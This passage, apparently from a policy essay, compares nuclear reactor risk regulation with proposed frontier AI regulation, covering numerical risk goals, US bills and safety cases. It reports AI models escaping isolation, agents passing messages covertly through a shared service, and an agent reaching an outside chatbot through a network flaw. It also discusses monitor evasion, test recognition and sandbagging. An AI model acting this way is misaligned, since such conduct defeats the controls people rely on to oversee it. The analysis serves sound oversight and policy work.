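| A criminal gets past the safeguards and a company's defenders | tests of some parts, judgment about the whole |
| Attacks and losses without AI | threat reports and past cases, with expert review |
| Extra attackers, attempts and damage because of AI | expert opinion, with a wide spread |
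| The damage society would accept | no agreed figure |

The nuclear chain has different strengths. Its objective for deaths is explicit, and test records exist for many individual pumps and valves, but the combined frequency of core damage is nearly impossible to check. A cyber model could be easier to check because attacks happen every day. If it predicted that ransomware losses would triple within a year and they stayed flat, analysts would know that something was wrong. They would know the same about a PRA if accident precursors appeared far more or less often than it implied. The cyber check would be rough, since many victims conceal attacks, defenders use AI too, and it is hard to tell which attacks would have failed without AI.

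No such check exists for a loss of human control over AI, the main danger the proposed limits on perplexity are meant to prevent. Tests can show whether a model evades a monitor in a simulation, but the chance that this would lead to a catastrophe, and how much a given limit would lower that chance, are still matters of opinion.

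## Whether an AI regulator could combine numbers and judgment

Only one of the five principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174 has numerical guidelines, the principle that any increase in risk should be small. A licensee meets the other four mainly with engineering arguments. An AI regulator could therefore try the same method before anyone can estimate AI risk well.

Several researchers have suggested borrowing from reactor regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons, treaties or the 1940s, but one group concerns domestic safety rules, including a proposal by Wasil et al. to require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, as in modern nuclear regulation.

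### The legal standards on offer

In early December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the closest to reactor licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

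All three appear to express acceptable risk in words. That can be workable, since "adequate protection" has no number either. But adequate protection gets most of its practical meaning from a large body of regulations, and a new AI regulator would start with almost none. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Those bounds could be numerical, but officials would have no basis for deriving them without an objective for risk.

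The bills may also differ on who has to prove what. Under a licensing law, a developer that can't show its model meets the standard can't release it. A regulator that only has the power to block releases may have to show that a model is dangerous before acting. The inspector general thought the NRC staff had acted as if they had that burden at Davis-Besse.

State laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. An Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The version of the New York bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

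California's law sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Thus 10,000 separate cyberattacks that each cost $200,000 would not count, although they would cost $2 billion in total. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft dropped the single-incident condition. The NRC's health objectives, by contrast, limit probability but not the size of an accident.

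### The five principles applied to a model

**Compliance** would mean that a release meets the rules in force or that the developer openly asks for an exemption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and carry them out. The weakness is that each developer writes its own rules. The South Texas operator needed four exemptions from the NRC because it couldn't meet the agency's rules. OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its safety rules were outdated and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The revision was sensible, because an unreleased model had just reached outside systems during a test, but a company that can revise its own rules never has to ask for an exemption.

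Defense in depth is the principle that developers have taken up most fully. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies it from training to release. The four layers are training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm.

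Two incidents tested these layers. In July 2026, a model escaped its isolation during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that should have been separate left messages for one another in a shared service for software packages, which also gave them a route to the internet. A reactor engineer would call this a common-cause failure, because one weak component defeated two barriers. In September, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Its monitoring now stops such jobs automatically, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

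Nobody has shown how independent the four layers are. A model disposed to mislead its developer would already have defeated the first layer and might also try to fool the monitor.

**Safety margins** would require safeguards to withstand more than the developer expects them to face. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a scale from other industries that grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed, from 1–10% in the lowest grade to 0.001–0.01% in the highest. A regulator could demand a particular grade for the filter that blocks hacking requests, but there is no accepted code for choosing the grade or running the test. The result could also become outdated as soon as someone found a new way around the filter. The South Texas strainer test has lasted better because nobody is trying to get debris past the strainer.

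**A small increase in risk** already has a counterpart, which developers call marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes them for measuring it against different baselines. Suppose that each of five successive models adds 20% to the risk from the one before:

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

Each step looks modest, but the risk has grown two and a half times. If a developer compares its model with a rival's equally dangerous one, the increase is zero. Small increases can accumulate at a reactor too, but the NRC has a ceiling on total core damage frequency. No regulator has set a similar ceiling for AI.

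**Monitoring** would mean watching a released model closely enough to notice if it did worse than the developer had assumed. OpenAI monitors most use of its frontier models and searches for misuse across accounts. State laws also require reports of some incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Neither practice sets in advance a failure rate at which the developer must withdraw the model. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. If that continues, a month without alarms will be weaker evidence of safety for each new model than for the last.

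### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer wants to replace model A with the more capable model B. The regulator considers an increase in expected cybercrime damage small if it is at most $25 million a year. The developer submits these figures:

| | Model A | Model B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal attempts per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | expert opinion |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 2% | 1% | outside testers |
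| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 10% | 30% | simulated networks |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | past cases |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $60 million | product of the rows above |

The increase is $20 million, so model B passes. But tests of the model can't show how many criminals will want to use it. If its abilities attracted twice as many attempts, the expected damage would be $120 million and the increase would be $80 million.

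The 1% figure also holds only if attempts fail independently. If criminals shared a trick that got half of all attempts past the safeguards, model B would cause $3 billion of damage a year and model A $1 billion. If each model has a 1% chance of such a year, the expected increase rises from $20 million to about $40 million, which is over the guideline. The decision then depends on how likely it is that the testers missed such a trick.

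The developer also reports that model B never tried to evade its monitor in 500 tests. If the model behaves the same way in use as in the tests, its true rate of evasion is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. If it recognized 450 of the tests and behaved better during them, only the other 50 count, and the limit rises to about 6%. If it did so in all 500, the tests provide no evidence about its behavior in use. No one can tell from the 500 results which tests the model recognized, but the developer can offer other evidence about that.

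| Principle | What a number could settle | What needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | whether the developer ran the required tests | whether those tests are enough |
| Defense in depth | how often each layer fails in tests | whether the layers would fail together |
| Safety margins | how much effort the safeguards withstood | whether attackers will use methods nobody tried |
| Small increase | success rates in tests | the number of attackers and the chance of a shared trick |
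| Monitoring | how often known tricks work after release | what the monitor misses |

The regulator could approve model B for vetted security professionals first, much as OpenAI does with some cyber capabilities through its Daybreak program. That would reduce the danger whichever estimate was right, but it would reveal little about how many criminals would use the model, because the vetting would keep them out. The regulator could then allow a general release on condition that the developer withdraw the model if more than 2% of attempts got past the safeguards. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but this condition would be useless if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), because nobody could recall every copy.

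### Safety cases and the people who can challenge them

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases like those of British nuclear operators. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" but concedes that nuclear standards of rigor are hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings complexity. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or hold the model back.

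OpenAI's own standard for that evidence is qualitative. Its *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most dangerous models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, likewise equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a real safety case shows a system meets a predetermined risk threshold in a defined use, and that AI companies have borrowed the term without the threshold or the defined use.

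The missing threshold is a defect, though many British nuclear safety cases also rest on qualitative arguments. The lack of a defined use is harder to fix, because people use a general-purpose model for things its developer never considered. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches a more manageable case built around two specific hazards: deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction.

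The quality of a safety case depends on the people who can dispute it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Outsiders have recently gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

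These assessors can ask where a number came from and publish their disagreement, which is much better than a company checking itself. But they work by agreement with the companies and have no legal power to stop a release. Other experts will find it harder to help, because an AI researcher without an access agreement may see only a summary of the tests. By contrast, the NRC has held since 1995 that the data supporting a PRA should be publicly available where appropriate, and outsiders such as Lyman and von Hippel have used published NRC analyses to dispute the agency's conclusions.

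Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organizations would do the verification, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But if developers chose their own verifiers, the verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that government assessments could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that government checks are effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

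Government evaluators can lose their independence too. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* criticizes 2025 executive orders for putting the NRC's rulemaking under White House oversight and imposing shorter licensing timelines. An AI regulator that copied the NRC's methods would need enough protection from such pressure to reject a number that the government wanted to accept.

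### The case for copying the NRC

Nuclear regulators proposed numerical goals well before they had reliable estimates of risk. According to the NRC history, the AEC staff suggested in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, two years before the first full probabilistic risk assessment appeared. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The Commission also set its 1986 safety goals before it had good estimates, which is partly why it did not base licensing decisions on the goals alone.

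The NRC's staff had to try applying the guideline for large releases before they discovered that it was far stricter than the Commission had intended. An AI regulator that waited for good estimates before setting goals would discover such mistakes later. A published goal also makes clear who chose the acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring risk. If neither a legislature nor a regulator sets a goal, the developers choose one in practice, whether or not they write it down.

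The main reply is that the NRC could tolerate poor numbers because it had other rules. When the Commission rejected WASH-1400's overall risk estimate in 1979, every plant still had to meet the NRC's deterministic requirements. An AI regulator that declined to base a decision on a number would have much less else to base it on. The NRC also took 12 years to get from the safety goals to Regulatory Guide 1.174. Reactors changed slowly during that time, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within months.

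A regulator has good reason to write some deterministic requirements first, because they don't depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. For example, it could require developers to train frontier models without internet access and to prove that they can stop a model quickly. OpenAI already does both.

### The case against

Reactor analysts had failure records for pumps and valves, well-understood physics and decades of regulations. AI regulators face deliberate misuse, systems that change whenever users connect them to new tools, and models that may behave differently when they recognize a test. Much of the danger from AI is more like sabotage than equipment failure, and the Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it considered the risk unmeasurable.

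Hatz lists other objections to the nuclear analogy. Kaushik, along with Klyman and Piliero, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon, and Stewart stresses that AI is hard to detect. These are stronger arguments against copying arms control than against copying reactor safety, which doesn't depend on finding hidden weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet risk thresholds like those for nuclear power, but they reject comparisons with the nuclear arms race and deny that anyone can assess a model's safety "in general".

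The NRC regulates sabotage without estimating how often it will happen, which weakens the objection about sabotage. Its security rules describe an attacker, called the design basis threat, that plant owners must be able to defend against. The NRC tests their guards with mock attacks. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skill, budget and time, and require a model's safeguards to withstand that attacker. Someone would still have to decide how strong the attacker should be, but experts can debate that more usefully than the yearly number of attacks.

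A developer can partly address the problem of models that recognize tests by assuming that the model is hostile and testing its containment instead of its intentions. OpenAI does this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The result is informative only if those models really try, and a model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hold back. Containment also protects people mainly before release. Once millions of customers have connected a model to their own files and accounts, its safety depends much more on how it behaves, and tests of behavior are the least reliable.
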